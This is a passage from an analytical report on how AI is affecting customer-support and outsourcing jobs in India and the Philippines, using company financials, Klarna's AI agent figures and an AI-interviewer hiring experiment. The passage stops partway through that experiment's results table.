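TeamLease Digital's chief executive, Neeti Sharma, blames automation and digitalisation for the fall in hiring. But the first drop probably came too early for generative AI to be the main cause, since hiring collapsed in the financial year that began in April 2023, only four months after ChatGPT came out. The end of the pandemic boom is a likelier explanation. NITI Aayog's *India's Technology Services* (2026), a later roadmap for the wider industry, puts revenue growth at 11 to 13% a year in 2020–22 and 7 to 8% in the following two years. The end of the boom explains less well why BPM hiring still had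 not recovered in the second year.

Reports of continued job growth usually refer to India's whole technology industry. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*, NASSCOM counted 5.67 million workers in financial year 2024 and 5.8 million in 2025, and projected 5.95 million for 2026. CNA presents the 135,000 extra jobs in the last of these years as growth in outsourcing, but BPM accounts for only about 28% of the industry's workers.

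Even this broader growth is slowing. *India's IT-BPM Hiring Slowdown* (2026), an outlook from the staffing firm HAN Digital, predicted fewer than 70,000 net additions between April and September 2026, down from about 95,000 a year earlier. Another HAN Digital report, covered in Outsource Accelerator's *India BFSI hiring jumps 20,000 roles as non-banking BPO cuts 50%*, found that hiring for outsourcing and support work outside banking and insurance had fallen by 40 to 50%, while banking and insurance added 15,000 to 20,000 operations jobs. The word "cuts" in the headline is misleading, because a company can halve its hiring without shrinking.

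Revenue has held up better than hiring. India Shipping News' *Indian BPO export growth outpaces IT services, trend to sustain in FY2026* reports an analysis by Kotak Institutional Equities in which outsourcing exports grew faster than IT services exports for several years in a row, as clients tried to cut costs. Business services, a category much wider than call centres, have more than doubled their share of India's GDP since before the pandemic, to 3.3%, according to Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026). When sales grow and headcount barely changes, revenue per worker rises, which has hardly happened in the Philippines.

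NASSCOM now expects this pattern to continue. In November 2026, a year after the roadmap it helped to produce, it wrote that growth was "decoupling from increase in headcount" and that contact centres faced "structural pressure" (Times of Oman, *AI may shrink traditional IT maintenance, call centre markets*, 2026). It expects a "reset" of 12 to 18 months, with moderate growth and some clients taking work back in-house.

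Worldwide figures make AI a more likely cause of the recent weakness. Revelio Labs found that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak and had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to rise and fall with other office work, but after ChatGPT's release it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. A general downturn would have hurt both. However, Philippine contact centres have continued to grow, so the pattern does not hold in every country.

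### Start-ups that sell replacements for support staff

Indian companies used chatbots before generative AI. Partnership on AI (2019) describes one that Axis Bank updated every 15 days after its launch. BPM employment grew strongly in the years that followed, so the spread of chatbots does not by itself show that people are losing work. However, chatbot sellers now promise more directly to replace staff.

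LimeChat, a start-up in Bengaluru, says its AI agents let clients handle 10,000 monthly queries with 80% fewer workers, according to BusinessWorld, which ran the same Reuters investigation. LimeChat's co-founder Nikhil Gupta told Reuters that the bots handle 70% of clients' customer complaints and that he planned to reach 90 to 95% within a year. He also said the company had helped automate 5,000 jobs across India.

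The company's accounts allow a rough check on the last claim. Gupta said that a client paying 100,000 rupees (about €970) a month automates the work of at least 15 agents for the price of three. At that price, LimeChat's 2024 sales of €1.3 million would cover the work of about 1,700 agents. Reaching 5,000 would require three times as much revenue. That is possible for a company whose sales had grown nineteen-fold in two years, but the disclosed figures do not confirm it. Even 5,000 jobs would be at most 0.25% of the customer service workforce in NITI Aayog's estimate.

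Haptik, a rival owned by the conglomerate Reliance, claims to cut support costs by 30% and has advertised a "full-time employee who never sleeps" for 10,000 rupees. Its revenue rose from less than €850,000 in 2020 to almost €15 million in 2024. The rise shows that companies are buying the product, but it doesn't measure how many people they have stopped employing.

LimeChat's customers confirm much less. Vipul Maheshwari of Honasa Consumer, which owns the personal-care brand Mamaearth, said its LimeChat bot tracks orders, recommends products during pregnancy and sometimes handles an agitated customer. He valued the bot because he could not keep expanding his support team without limit, but he did not say how many jobs it had replaced. Two other clients, the health products company Kapiva and the medical clothing and equipment brand Knya, did not answer Reuters' questions. Knya's bot could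 not support the claim that a million medical professionals trusted the brand's products when a reporter asked it to.

The clearest replacement confirmed by a customer was small. Samir Chaudhary, founder of the advertising agency The Media Ant, said a voice agent called Neha had replaced his six-person call centre and other bots had replaced 15 salespeople. His company had shrunk by 40% to about 100 people, so these bots account for roughly a third of the 67 or so jobs lost. All of these customers are Indian companies serving people in India. Their cuts would lower NITI Aayog's total but would not necessarily take work from outsourcers that serve foreign clients.

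### How India's position differs from that of the Philippines

Contact centres provide about 88% of Philippine outsourcing jobs. In India, the whole business process management (BPM) sector provides less than a third of the technology industry's jobs and about 19% of its revenue. Bizz Buzz's *Indian tech needs war-time CEOs, not peace-time managers* (2026) puts projected revenue for financial year 2026 at $59 billion for BPM, $149 billion for IT services, $63 billion for engineering and research, and $23 billion for software products.

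The Philippines overtook India as the largest call centre employer about 15 years ago, according to Fortune. NITI Aayog's figure for India, 2 to 2.5 million, is still larger than the 1.68 million in Philippine contact centres, probably because it includes people who work directly for Indian banks, retailers and other companies.

A collapse in call centres would damage India's economy less than that of the Philippines, because India has a larger share of software work. That protection is weaker than it was a few years ago, because AI also writes code. CNA reports that India's top IT companies added a net 17 employees in the first nine months of financial year 2026. A laid-off support agent would struggle to find a job at one of these companies, even with the right training.

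India also gets work from its domestic market, where technology demand grew by 7.9% in financial year 2026, compared with 5.6% for exports, according to Indian Startup News. Exports still brought in about $246 billion of the $315 billion total. An American law against offshoring would hurt the Philippine contact centre industry especially badly, because about 75% of its clients are in the United States, according to Manila Bulletin (2025). India is exposed too, since almost 60% of its technology services exports go there.

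Some domestic customers may prefer people to software. Makesh Sankaran, until recently head of the Indian outsourcer Altruist Technologies, told CNA that Altruist was recruiting because rural customers want somebody who can explain things and the government is outsourcing more. But low Indian wages have not kept automation out of this market. LimeChat's price implies that a support worker costs about 33,000 rupees a month, and LimeChat claims to be five times cheaper.

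India's many languages could protect jobs if chatbots handled them badly. Hindi already seems to offer little protection, since Kapiva's bot answered a reporter's question in a mixture of Hindi and English. Smaller languages may protect jobs for longer. NITI Aayog's 2026 roadmap calls for customised AI and multilingual platforms in the domestic market, so software may meet much of the new demand even there.

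## Teleperformance and Concentrix: how the largest outsourcers use AI

The national totals for the Philippines and India combine many companies and several kinds of work, so the effect of AI is hard to pick out. Individual companies report in more detail. Teleperformance, a French outsourcer that now trades as TP, had revenue of €10.2 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Results* (2026). Its American competitor Concentrix had revenue of about $9.8 billion in the year to November 2025, based on the growth forecast that Concentrix (2026) gave investors in June. Concentrix has about 455,000 employees, more than a fifth of them in the Philippines.

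Both companies are much larger than they were in 2022, mainly because each bought a big European competitor in 2023. Teleperformance bought Majorel, and Concentrix bought Webhelp. More recent figures are therefore a better guide to AI's effect. Teleperformance's 2025 revenue fell by 0.7% in euros but grew by 1% excluding the effects of exchange rates and acquisitions. Its personnel costs rose by 0.7% to almost €7 billion, or 68% of revenue. Pay rises and acquisitions explain some of that increase, so it doesn't show how much headcount changed. But the wage bill would probably have shrunk if Teleperformance had been replacing support agents with AI on a large scale.

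### From the customer's call to the closing notes

Outsourcers combine their tools differently for each client. The sequence below is typical, and follows an imaginary customer whose broadband has failed.

Routing software identifies the customer and what they want. Older systems offered a menu of numbered options, while a language model lets people describe the problem in their own words. The software then sends the customer either to an AI agent or to a person with the right skills and language. Teleperformance works with Parloa, which makes AI agents for customer service. To fix an internet connection, an AI agent might test the line and restart the router, then pass the customer to a person if the connection still fails.

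Automating the simplest contacts is an old practice. In *Call center employees in the Philippines aren't worried about AI* (Lim, 2025), Laurent Junique, head of the outsourcer TDCX, says password resets once made up 10 to 15% of the calls TDCX handled for one airline. TDCX automated them long ago.

If the broadband customer reaches a human agent, an AI assistant transcribes the conversation, searches the client's manuals and the customer's account, and suggests what to try next. Each step can go wrong. For example, if the software mistranscribes the name of the router, it may find instructions for a different model.

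Renz Miguel Marquez, who trains support agents in Makati for an American company's broadband service, told Lim that his call centre had used such an assistant for about two years. Problems took less time to solve, and agents used the extra time to sell more products to callers. In that case the client may gain sales while calls stay about as long, so the tool need not reduce the number of agents. Marquez and another Filipino worker also said their tools sometimes proposed solutions that did not apply. They spoke in January 2025, and the models have improved a lot since.

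When a customer speaks another language, software can translate chat and email in both directions. Phone calls are harder because the software must recognise the speech, translate it and speak the result without a long pause. Teleperformance's *2026 first half results* (2026) report a steady increase in the minutes billed in the second quarter by LanguageLine, its interpreting subsidiary, so human interpreters evidently still have plenty of customers. However, many interpreters work where mistakes can do serious harm, such as in hospitals, and a client may accept less accurate translation for a question about a late parcel.

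After the call, the software drafts a summary, which the support agent corrects and saves. The next person to deal with the customer will rely on it, so an error can cause trouble later. The transcript may also go to software that scores the conversation.

Both companies report rapid adoption. Teleperformance had more than 1,100 AI projects running at the end of June 2026, 2.3 times as many as a year earlier. In the spring quarter, Concentrix signed five times as many deals for its iX Suite of AI products as it had a year earlier. These figures don't measure how many conversations the tools handle or how much clients pay for them.

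### Accent conversion for Indian support agents

Teleperformance has partnered with and invested in Sanas, whose software changes a speaker's accent during a call. The stake is probably small. According to its accounts, Teleperformance spent a total of €26 million on "other financial assets" in 2025, which probably includes its minority investments in several AI companies.

As a support agent in India talks into a headset, accent-conversion software cuts the sound into very short pieces, and a neural network separates the words from the agent's pronunciation. It then generates speech with the same words in an accent more familiar to the customer. The new speech is meant to keep the agent's voice, rhythm and emotion. The customer hears only the generated version.

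All this has to happen within a fraction of a second. The correct pronunciation of a sound can depend on what comes next, so the software would make fewer mistakes if it waited longer, but a long delay makes people talk over each other. The software does not change grammar or word choice, and changing the agent's speech does not help the agent understand the customer.

The practical case for the software is that customers ask agents to repeat themselves less often, which makes calls shorter and less frustrating for both sides. Agents may also face less abuse from callers who object to being served from abroad. Outsourcers could hire people who know the product well but whom they would otherwise reject because of their accent. This matters in a country where a call centre job often pays better than the alternatives.

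Critics object that accent-changing software hides a worker's identity to satisfy other people's prejudice. An agent who has spoken English all her life may reasonably resent software that treats her accent as a fault. Customers may also feel deceived if they learn that the voice was artificial. These objections are stronger when the customer understands the agent but dislikes her accent than when the customer can't follow her. Letting agents switch the software off and telling customers about it would address part of the criticism, but managers could still press agents to keep it on, particularly if pay depends on customer ratings.

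Accent conversion could bring work to India or help other countries take work from it. Teleperformance reports strong growth in India in the first half of 2026, but it attributes this to demand for cheaper offshore services and does not mention accent conversion. It also calls Egypt a key growing location for offshore work.

An outsourcer could test the claims about service quite easily by turning the software on for randomly chosen shifts. It could then compare shifts with and without the software by how often customers ask for something again, how many come back with the same problem, and how many become abusive.

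### Who gains when contacts become shorter

Ammachchi reports that clients are increasingly paying outsourcers for business outcomes instead of hours of labour. But nearly all of Concentrix's revenue still comes from billing by the hour or transaction. Teleperformance says its outcome-based work and back-office services together bring in over 15% of revenue, so outcome-based work alone must bring in less than the combined figure.

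Teleperformance's outcome-based work consists of sales, debt collection and persuading customers not to cancel. The results of this work are easy to measure in money. Ordinary customer support is harder to price by outcome because a customer who has given up looks much like one whose problem is solved.

In a hypothetical contract, support agents solve 10,000 customer problems a month at 9 minutes each, or 1,500 hours in total. The client pays $14 an hour, and the outsourcer's costs are $10 an hour. An AI assistant that costs $1,000 a month then cuts the time to 7.5 minutes per problem.

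| Contract | Hours | Client pays | Outsourcer's costs | Outsourcer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, before AI | 1,500 | $21,000 | $15,000 | $6,000 |
| Hourly, with AI | 1,250 | $17,500 | $13,500 | $4,000 |
| $2.10 per solved problem, with AI | 1,250 | $21,000 | $13,500 | $7,500 |
| $2.00 per solved problem, with AI | 1,250 | $20,000 | $13,500 | $6,500 |
| $2.10 per solved problem, 10% unsolved | 1,250 | $18,900 | $13,500 | $5,400 |

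The client does best when it pays by the hour and the outsourcer still installs the assistant, but installing it would cut the outsourcer's profit by a third. A price of $2.00 per solved problem leaves both companies better off than before and discourages the outsourcer from rushing customers off the phone. At $2.10, the outsourcer earns less than it did before AI if more than about 7% of problems remain unsolved.

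In every version with AI, the support agents lose 250 hours of work a month, or about two full-time jobs out of twelve or thirteen. The contract determines which company gets the saving, and the agents share in it only if their employer raises pay or wins more work.

Payment by result can also harm customers. An outsourcer that earns a fee for each person who decides not to cancel has a reason to make cancelling difficult.

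Teleperformance and Concentrix do not appear to be keeping most of the savings from AI, because their profit margins are not rising. Teleperformance's margin before one-off costs was 13.6% in the first half of 2026, the same as a year earlier. At Concentrix, the direct cost of providing services grew by 7% in the half-year to May while revenue grew by 4%, and the adjusted operating margin for the spring quarter fell from 12.6% to 11.9%. However, higher wages and tougher competition could have used up savings that AI produced. Concentrix's chief executive, Chris Caldwell, said in June that the company's mix of AI and services was lowering clients' costs, which include what they pay Concentrix.

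### Sales in 2026

| Quarter of 2026 | Teleperformance, like-for-like | Concentrix, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| First | −2.2% | +5.4% |
| Second | −1.2% | +1.9% |
| Third | −1.2% | −1.2% |

The table compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. Concentrix's financial quarters end a month before Teleperformance's. A weaker dollar raised Concentrix's reported growth in the first two quarters. Without currency effects, its second-quarter growth was 0.6%.

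Teleperformance's revenue fell by 1.7% in the first half, mainly because of Trust & Safety, its content moderation business, where workers check posts and videos against a platform's rules. Without this business, revenue would have grown by 1.7%. These percentages imply that Trust & Safety brought in roughly €160 million less than a year before. Teleperformance blames faster automation, which reduced the volume of work, and stronger competition. The change was abrupt, since in 2025 the company was still reporting new moderation contracts in Latin America and growing volumes in Southeast Asia.

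Customer care, the largest part of the company, grew by a low single-digit percentage over the same half-year. It grew slightly faster in the third quarter than in the second, according to ABC Bourse's *TP ajuste son objectif de chiffre d'affaires 2026* (2026). The difference may be because moderation consists of many separate judgements, which software can make in bulk without talking to anybody. Moderation clients are also often technology companies that can build the software themselves.

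Revenue is an imperfect guide to jobs because prices differ between countries. Suppose a client pays $30 an hour for support agents in the United States and moves the work to India for $12. The outsourcer's revenue from that client falls by 60%, although the same number of people are working. Teleperformance's *First-quarter 2026 revenue* (2026) gives increased offshoring as one reason for the weak start to the year, along with new contracts that were slow to get going because of geopolitical turmoil. Some of the lost revenue may therefore reflect jobs that moved to India or Egypt. Price increases raise revenue without adding jobs, so the growth in customer care revenue does not prove that the customer care workforce grew.

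Automation alone is a poor explanation for how Concentrix's sales changed across industries in the half-year to May. Sales to technology and consumer electronics companies fell by 5%, as one would expect if technology companies automate their support first, but sales to healthcare clients fell by 10%. Sales to retail, travel and e-commerce clients rose by 10%, even though online shops receive many of the questions that AI handles most easily, such as where a parcel is.

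Concentrix's outlook got worse in the autumn. StockStory's *Concentrix (NASDAQ:CNXC) Reports Sales Below Analyst Estimates In Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) puts the company's fourth-quarter revenue forecast at about $2.44 billion, more than 4% below the year before. Part of that drop may come from selling a business, since Concentrix had $203 million of assets up for sale in May.

### New roles and job cuts

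Outsourcers often answer worries about job losses by pointing to new kinds of work. Ayeng (2026) reports in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* that the Philippine contact centre association CXAP lists prompt engineers, AI trainers or supervisors, AI ethicists and "Gen AI maintenance officers" among the emerging roles, but the list includes no numbers. CXAP's president, Haidee Enriquez, argued that employment growth in 2025 counters the common belief that AI displaces workers, but the 60,000 jobs added that year include ordinary support agents. CXAP was still forecasting 2.3 million contact centre workers by 2028, but a month later IBPAP cut its forecast for the entire industry to at most 2.14 million.

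Teleperformance's Data Services for AI business employs people to label and check the data that developers use to train their models. It grew by a strong double-digit percentage in the first half of 2026, but the company did not publish the unit's revenue or headcount. The closest available figure is NITI Aayog's mention of "thousands" of annotators, trainers and testers. If there were 5,000 such jobs, they would equal about 1% of Concentrix's workforce. Teleperformance also bought Agents Only, a crowdsourcing platform, to strengthen this business. Crowdsourcing usually means paying people by the task, so the business could grow a lot without creating many regular jobs.

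It is also uncertain how long the new roles will last. Content moderation was a promising new line of work for outsourcers until recently. Data labelling could decline too if AI systems become good enough to check each other's answers, although more advanced models may need more checking by human experts.

Ammachchi reports that Concentrix expects its planned site in Quezon City to create 4,000 jobs, equal to about 4% of its Philippine workforce. That is a substantial investment for a company supposedly in decline. If Concentrix lost staff at the rate TaskUs reports, however, it would have to hire more than 26,000 people a year in the Philippines to stay the same size. The new site would add about two months' worth of that hiring, provided none of the jobs move there from another office.

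Concentrix spent $100 million on restructuring and on acquiring and integrating other companies in the six months to May, up from $35 million a year earlier. Because the total combines these costs, it can't be used to estimate job losses.

Teleperformance is more open about where it is cutting. In February 2026 it announced a programme to use AI in recruitment, training, workforce planning, supervision and quality checks, and to remove layers of management. It expected to save more than €100 million a year. By July it had raised the target to between €150 million and €170 million, and expected to spend €120 million to €140 million on restructuring in 2026. If all the savings came from pay, they would equal a little over 2% of the company's 2025 personnel costs. The actual percentage is probably lower because the programme also covers purchasing and other expenses.

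These cuts fall mainly on the staff who work around the support agents, a group that most forecasts of AI's effect on call centres leave out. The cuts also affect the agents' chances of promotion. Teleperformance filled 68% of its management positions from within in 2025, so an agent who hoped to become a team leader may find fewer openings even if her own job is safe.

Teleperformance's global agreement with the union federation UNI expired on 31 May, in the same half-year. The company says UNI's recent positions have made a new agreement more difficult. It says it will honour its existing agreements with local unions and set up employee forums by the end of 2026. The forums will be consultative, so they could question the cuts but not block them.

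### What investors feared

Investors have treated outsourcers as likely to be harmed by AI, though their estimates of the harm have changed sharply. Concentrix's shares fell 22.3% after its June results, even though sales for the quarter were within its forecast. Teleperformance's shares dropped 11.5% to €45.99 the next morning, according to ABC Bourse's *TP (ex-Teleperformance) plonge dans le sillage de son concurrent américain Concentrix* (2026). By 5 November, Teleperformance's shares had risen 76% to €80.80, although its comparable sales fell again between July and September.

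That evening Teleperformance lowered its forecast for 2026 from growth of 0 to 2% to a decline of 1.5 to 2.5%, according to ABC Bourse's *Après un été délicat, TP anticipe désormais un recul de ses ventes* (2026). The company blamed the faster fall in Trust & Safety and worse conditions across the industry. Its shares lost almost 16% the next day. On 30 November they fell by more than 5% after the bank UBS, which feared a lasting decline because of AI, cut its target price by 42%, according to BFM Bourse's *Teleperformance décroche, UBS craint un déclin durable lié à l'IA*.

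Sales have fallen slowly so far. Teleperformance's like-for-like revenue fell 1.5% in the first nine months of 2026, and its Indian business was still growing in the first half. Jefferies predicted in 2025 that India's call centres would lose half their revenue in five years, which would be a much faster decline of about 13% a year.

Investors have some reason for concern, however. The midpoint of Teleperformance's new forecast implies that sales will fall by about 3.5% in the last quarter of 2026, its worst quarter of the year, when Concentrix also expects a larger drop. The loss of moderation work also happened within about a year, which suggests that steady sales in customer care are weak evidence about the next few years. In July, Teleperformance was still aiming for 4 to 6% growth in 2028, but it now plans to revise its 2028 targets in the first half of 2027.

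## Klarna: a client that automated its outsourced support

An outsourcer can also lose work when a client uses software to handle customers' queries before they reach a support agent. The best-known example is Klarna, a Swedish payments company that lets online shoppers pay later or in instalments. Its shares have traded in New York since September 2025, so readers can check its claims about AI against its regulatory filings.

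In December 2023 Klarna stopped hiring anyone except engineers, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. On 27 February 2024 Klarna (2024) announced that software built with OpenAI had been answering its customers for a month. The software, which Klarna calls an assistant, is an AI agent that can manage refunds and returns.

That month, the software handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". Customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11 and were as satisfied as with human agents. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the software to add $40 million to its profit in 2024.

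Some of these comparisons probably make the software look better than it is. If it took the simplest questions, it would have had shorter conversations and customers who were easier to please without being any better than a human agent. A randomised experiment avoids this problem, and the second Taobao experiment, discussed later, comes closer to one.

### What "the work of 700" measures

The figure of 700 is a workload expressed as a number of workers, not a count of jobs lost. OpenAI's *Klarna*, a case study of its customer, repeats the figure without explaining how it was calculated, but the other figures allow a rough check.

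If a full-time support agent spends 120 hours a month with customers, as in the earlier staffing example, 700 agents provide 84,000 hours, or about 2.2 minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. If every conversation had taken 11 minutes of an agent's time, Klarna would have needed about 3,500 agents.

Several things could explain the gap. The 11 minutes are the customer's time, which may include waiting, and a human agent can often handle several chats at once. The AI agent may have taken the shorter chats, and some of its conversations may have ended with a person anyway. So the 700 isn't obviously inflated and, if anything, is low for so many conversations.

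The figure of 700 agents is also modest compared with the number of people who remained. In May 2025 Klarna was still using a "few thousand" outsourced agents, according to EMARKETER. If that meant only 2,000, and the AI agent had already replaced 700 others, it had removed about a quarter of the human work while handling two-thirds of the chats. People also answered the harder chats and the enquiries that came through other channels.

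In November 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told investors that the AI agent was doing the work of more than 853 people and had saved around $60 million, according to the trade publication CXM (2025). That is 22% more than the original 700. But Klarna's active customers increased by 28% in 2025, so the agent may have been doing more because more people were asking for help, rather than because it could handle a larger share of their questions.

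Klarna's expected saving of $40 million works out at about $57,000 for each of the 700 agents, whereas Concentrix's annual revenue is only about $21,500 per employee. Either much of the replaced work had been done in high-wage countries, or the $40 million included benefits other than lower labour costs. Replacing 700 agents in the Philippines or India would probably save a client much less.

### A smaller contract without a layoff

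The AI agent mostly took work from other companies' employees, because Klarna outsources its customer service (Fortune, 2024). Klarna also planned to shrink its own workforce, according to the same article.

Klarna's headcount fell by 49% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, according to Klarna's *Form 6-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator. Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg Television that the company avoided layoffs by "simply not recruiting", according to HR Review's *AI halved Klarna workforce without layoffs, says chief*. But outsourced support agents are on other companies' payrolls, so Klarna's headcount would not normally include them.

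A client that wants fewer outsourced agents can order fewer hours or send fewer chats without waiting for anyone to resign. If an outsourcer had 3,000 people working for a client like Klarna, and they left at the TaskUs rate of 26.6% a year, it would need ten or eleven months to lose 700 of them without dismissing anyone. Klarna's AI agent took on the work of that many agents in its first month, and contracts like Concentrix's let a client leave on 30 to 90 days' notice. Until enough agents resign, the outsourcer must find the surplus agents other work, pay them to wait or dismiss them.

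At Concentrix's average revenue per employee, 700 agents bring in about $15 million a year, or 0.15% of the company's revenue. An outsourcer of that size can absorb the loss of one such contract, and new clients may well replace it. If a hundred clients each automated the work of 700 agents, the company would lose about 15% of its revenue.

Klarna would report no layoffs, and the outsourcer might not mention AI in its records. That is one reason clients' announcements are a poor guide to jobs in the Philippines and India.

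### The hiring of 2025

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had weighed too heavily in Klarna's decisions, and the company began hiring so that customers could always speak to a person. EMARKETER called this a sharp reversal. NITI Aayog attributed the rehiring to lower quality.

Klarna's hiring began as a pilot with two support agents, which the company described as an "addition, not a rehire or reversal", according to City AM's *Klarna’s AI push takes centre stage ahead of IPO*. Klarna had an obvious interest in describing it that way, since it was about to sell shares partly on the strength of its AI. But the later figures support the description. By November, Klarna was crediting its AI agent with the work of 853 people, up from 700.

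Klarna's launch figures showed that customers were as satisfied with the AI agent as with human agents and made fewer repeat enquiries. Fifteen months later, Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, admitted that Klarna had paid too much attention to cost. Both can be true if the AI agent handled ordinary questions well but customers with unusual or upsetting problems struggled to reach someone who could help. If there were few such customers, their low ratings would barely have changed the average.

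According to EMARKETER, Klarna meant its new recruits to replace the outsourced agents. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* cites reports that Klarna was recruiting its own customers, who know the product and can log in when demand rises. Sacra also describes a plan to use people for VIP service while AI handles the easy questions. If the pilot grew, an outsourcer could lose the simple chats to software and the difficult ones to people Klarna recruits directly.

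Klarna's finance chief, Niclas Neglen, defended the broader strategy when the company listed its shares. He told Reuters that AI was "definitely not just a cost play" because it would also improve the service (The Star, *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025).

### Klarna's spending up to 2026

Klarna reports its spending on "customer service and operations". This category covers more than support, but it is a better test of the automation than an estimate of how many people's work the software does.

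| Period | Customer service and operations | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | – |
| 2023 | $240 million | −16% |
| 2024 | $203 million | −15% |
| 2025 | about $206 million | +1% |
| First half of 2026 | $112 million | +10% |

The first three figures come from the prospectus for Klarna's share sale, as quoted by the newsletter Fintech Takes. The 2025 total is the sum of Klarna's quarterly figures and is slightly too low, because the fourth-quarter figure leaves out share-based pay and some other items.

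Fintech Takes points out that spending fell by $47 million in 2023, before Klarna launched its AI agent, and by only $37 million in 2024. This is a good reason to doubt that AI explains the whole decline. However, the 2024 fall is close to the $40 million Klarna had predicted, and the value of purchases through Klarna rose by 27% between 2022 and 2024, so support costs might have started rising again in 2024 without the AI agent. The totals don't show how much of the saving came from AI and how much from other cuts already under way.

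The last quarter of 2025 looked better for automation. Klarna's spending on customer service and operations rose by 2% after adjusting for exchange rates, while the value of purchases rose by 23%. Klarna credited AI with helping to keep costs down. But some of the cost of running the AI agent may be counted in the technology budget, which grew by 32% after the same adjustment.

By mid-2026 that advantage had disappeared. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) put spending on customer service and operations at $58 million, up from $51 million a year before. Excluding share-based pay and similar items, and adjusted for exchange rates, this spending rose by about 15%, the same rate as purchases. Active customers grew by only 8%, so Klarna was spending more on each of them.

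Klarna had become more like a bank, so the increase does not necessarily mean that the AI agent had got worse. The number of people using its payment card rose from 1.3 million to 6.5 million in a year, and its longer instalment loans grew by 82%. A customer with a disputed card payment or a missed loan instalment probably needs more help than one asking when a bill is due. Klarna may also have chosen to spend more on human service after the complaints about quality. The increase is mildly encouraging for an outsourcer, but it doesn't show whether the extra money went to outsourced agents, Klarna's own recruits or other operations.

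### How many contacts AI resolves alone

The two-thirds figure in Klarna's announcement is the share of chats in which the AI agent took part, not the share it resolved without a person. Some customers may have asked for a human after the first reply, and others may have given up. Sellers' claims, such as LimeChat's figure of 70% for its Indian clients, often have the same weakness.

The definition can change the result a lot. Suppose that 1,000 customers start a chat with an AI agent:

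| What happens | Chats left | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 customers go on to a person | 750 | 75% |
| Another 100 leave without an answer | 650 | 65% |
| Another 90 return with the same problem within a week | 560 | 56% |

A company could call any of these three percentages its resolution rate. The first counts everyone who did not reach a person, including people who closed the window in frustration. The second requires a way to tell satisfied customers from those who gave up, such as a survey or a second AI system that reads the transcripts. The third is closest to what a customer would mean by "resolved", but it depends on how long the company waits before counting a case as resolved and whether it notices when customers phone because the chat didn't help them.

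The percentage also depends on whether the company divides by chats or by all contacts. If only 60% of contacts arrive by chat and people answer all the others, the 560 resolved chats are 34% of all contacts. Even 34% overstates the labour saved if the AI agent handles the shorter contacts.

In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Klarna did not report the share of chats that go to the AI agent or the share it resolves alone. The spending figures are therefore more reliable evidence, though indirect. If the share resolved by the AI agent alone had jumped in the year to June 2026, and the mix of questions had stayed the same, support costs should have grown more slowly than purchases. They grew at the same rate. Either the AI agent's share did not rise much, or harder questions and better human service offset the saving. An outsourcer negotiating with a client would want to know which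 explanation is right. The client could find out by tracking a random sample of chats for a few weeks to see whether each customer needed further help.

### Predictions by Altman and Siemiatkowski

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the most quoted prediction about this work in 2025, when he said that human jobs in customer support would be "totally, totally gone". In May 2026 he said he was "delighted to be wrong", which could be read as withdrawing that prediction.

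Sam Altman spoke by video to a Commonwealth Bank of Australia conference in Sydney on 26 May, according to Cyber Daily's *Altman says AI won’t create a job apocalypse* (2026) and TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*. He said he had been wrong about AI's effect on entry-level white-collar jobs in general, where he had expected more losses by then. In the same appearance, he maintained that some kinds of work, including customer support, would largely disappear, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely*.

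Altman said OpenAI had mostly foreseen the technology correctly but had been "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications", according to CX Today's *Sam Altman Softens Stance on AI Replacing Jobs*. This is relevant to contact centres because whether support jobs vanish depends not only on the technology but also on contracts, customers' patience and how many more questions people ask when help is cheap. By his own account, Altman has been much less reliable at predicting such social and economic factors. He also sells the technology, so he benefits when companies believe it can replace their support agents.

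Siemiatkowski's predictions are easier to check because they concern his own company. In August 2024 he spoke of reducing Klarna to about 2,000 employees, without a deadline. It had about 3,000 in late 2025. In February 2026 he expected his white-collar workforce to shrink by a third by 2030, according to a headline on Fortune's *Klarna* page. That would leave about 2,000 people, so he has kept roughly the same target and added a date. Neither number includes outsourced support agents, so Klarna could reach 2,000 employees while buying more outsourced support than it does now, or none at all.

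## AI interviews for customer service jobs in the Philippines

Klarna used AI to reduce the number of support agents it needed. Outsourcers also use AI to choose which agents to hire, and they hire constantly because staff turnover is high. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company owned by Teleperformance, received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines between March and June 2025. In *Voice AI in Firms*, the economists Jabarian and Henkel (2025) used these applications for a field experiment comparing AI and human interviewers.

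The jobs were entry-level posts serving large American and European companies. They paid 16,000 to 25,000 pesos a month, or about $280 to $435.

### How the experiment worked

PSG does little screening before the interview. It found 67,056 of the applications eligible and randomly assigned 40,103 to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a group in which applicants could choose between the two.

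The AI interviewer, called Anna, spoke to applicants by phone. Speech recognition turned each answer into text, a language model trained on thousands of earlier interviews picked the next question, and a synthetic voice read it aloud. The pause between answer and question averaged less than two seconds. At the start of the call, Anna told applicants that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision.

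Human recruiters and Anna followed the same guide, which covered up to 14 topics. They asked where applicants lived, whether they could work changing shifts, why they had left earlier jobs, how much they expected to earn and when they could start. Both could ask follow-up questions, for example about a gap in employment. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes.

Applicants who completed the interview then took a half-hour test of English and analytical skills. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer. Recruiters judged the applicants they had interviewed, and PSG's scheduling software divided the AI interviews among them.

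### Offers, job starts and retention

In a survey after the experiment, 61% of PSG's recruiters guessed that Anna's AI interviews would be of lower quality, and only 15% guessed that they would lead to more offers.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 1.0 (0.5 to 1.6) |
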